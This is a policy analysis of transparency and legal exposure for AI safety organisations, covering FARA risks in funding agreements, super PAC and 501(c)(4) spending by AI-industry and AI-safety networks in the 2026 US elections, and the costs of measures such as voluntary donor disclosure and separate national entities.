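A small group may find it hard to show that it would have done the work anyway, since it probably applied for funding because it couldn't afford the project. As evidence, it could keep a strategy paper from before the application that includes the project, or pay for part of the project with other money.

Standard legal language can also cause trouble. In the conference case, the department noted that the agreement expressly created "a principal-agent or employment relationship", which the nonprofit may not have intended. FARA.us advises American groups to check for such clauses and to record joint projects in a memorandum of understanding instead of a contract. Removing such a clause is sensible, but renaming the agreement will not help a group that follows its funder's instructions.

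### AI money in the 2026 elections

In 2026, AI organizations on both sides had more to disclose about election spending than about anything else. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors lighter regulation, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and technology investors. It and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). On the other side, AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October, according to Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026). The figures are not directly comparable because the first is money raised and the second is money spent.

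Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First, each combine super PACs with a 501(c)(4). Together they spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that $21.3 million of that went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary in New York.

The two sides used super PACs and 501(c)(4)s differently. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that Leading the Future disclosed all the donors to its super PAC. It also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that runs advertisements about legislation and does not have to name its donors. On the safety side, a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs. Its only publicly known donor was the AI company Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that the money not be used to influence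 federal elections. The $5.5 million therefore had to come from other donors, whom voters could not identify.

Voters can't learn everything about a super PAC from its list of donors either. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center announced a complaint alleging that two super PACs in Leading the Future's network hid what they bought by paying shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). Bloomberg Government reports that, according to the complaint, each super PAC sent more than 90 percent of its spending to two Delaware corporations registered on the same day (*AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026).

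The advertisements may not mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one from Think Big, part of the same network, that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA". Another ad it describes called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A voter who saw either ad would have to look up the sponsor to learn that the AI industry had an interest in the race.

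If Congress passed the DISCLOSE Act, which covers transfers between groups, it would most affect Public First Action's larger donors, who are now anonymous. It would change little for Leading the Future's super PAC, whose donors are already public. Build American AI would be affected only if its advertisements or transfers counted as election spending. Voters and journalists would learn more about who funds election spending.

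Disclosure could also hurt some employees of AI companies. Curi reports that researchers at these companies have given to the safety side, sometimes against their employers' priorities. An engineer whose name appears on a donor list may worry about a promotion or the next job, while a wealthy investor can easily withstand public criticism. A high threshold for disclosure would protect many of these employees. A charity that publishes research and stays out of elections would have nothing new to report.

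### Should the movement disclose more than the law requires?

Many AI safety groups want companies to publish their safety tests, report accidents and let outsiders check their claims. Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue. Transformer argues that this makes the group's anonymous election money hard to defend and its criticism of the other side for hiding its aims less convincing.

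The two kinds of transparency serve different purposes. A company that builds a dangerous system could harm millions of people who never agreed to the risk, but an undisclosed donation can't do that directly. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who openly gave $500,000 to one of the network's super PACs, told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) this way "seems pretty standard".

But companies also defend secrecy by saying that it is standard practice and that disclosure would help their opponents. A movement that rejects those arguments from companies should not rely on them when it spends millions on elections. The argument for disclosure is weaker for small donors to a research charity, who are not trying to influence elections and may have good reasons to fear exposure. A reasonable policy would be to publish all large institutional grants and large gifts for election work, and keep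 smaller donors private.

### Protective measures and their costs

Good grant terms are the least burdensome protection, though the funder gives up some control and may learn less about what its money achieved. The terms also have to match what happens in practice, because investigators can compare them with emails. Their value could change, because the Justice Department has a pending proposal to weigh many factors when deciding whether a foreign interest predominates, even when no foreign government is involved. Covington notes that the department has given no date for a final rule.

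LDA registration adds little burden for a group that already lobbies Congress, and it puts the group's work on a public register that carries no stigma. Registration doesn't help a group that works for a foreign government or runs only public campaigns. A charity must also keep its lobbying within the limit set by tax law.

A group with an unusual arrangement can ask the Justice Department for an opinion instead of guessing how the law applies. But the group must describe its plans to the department that could prosecute it, and the opinion may be unfavorable. FARA.us calls these opinions "notoriously inconsistent". A group should probably ask before a project starts, when it can still change the plan, and only after a lawyer has checked whether a simple change would remove the problem.

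Separate organizations in each country help when each has its own board, budget and fundraising. If one office still makes all the decisions, the separation gives little legal protection, and a critic may call the local branch a shell. Separate organizations also require paying for several audits and sets of lawyers, which is a lot for a small group. Andrea reported that ControlAI had fewer than 15 people, with only one each in Canada and Germany.

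Voluntary disclosure makes it harder to accuse a group of hiding its donors, but it doesn't stop other accusations and can supply evidence for them. Americans for Public Trust, for example, used five European foundations' published records against them. Its newer database covers 523 American nonprofits, according to *Watchdog unleashes database to expose 'loopholes'* (Briceno, 2026). A group on such a list is in a better position if it has already explained what each grant paid for and who proposed the work. The group should ask donors before naming them, and accept that some will leave.

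More varied funding would make a group less dependent on any one donor, but it takes years to build. To raise a tenth of a $2 million budget in gifts of $50, a group needs 4,000 donors a year and staff to find them. New large donors may tie a group to the AI companies instead. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. TNW points out that the groups that examine AI companies would then depend on the value of those companies. An organization that replaced one foundation with twenty donors who work at Anthropic could still look like Anthropic's ally.

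Litigation is the last resort, and it works best against a specific demand, such as the subpoena for donors' names in *First Choice*. Even in that case, the group took more than two years to win just the right to have its case heard. A small AI safety group would need a lawyer willing to work for free, or a reserve large enough to pay both its staff and its legal bills, and it should find out whether it has either before a subpoena arrives.
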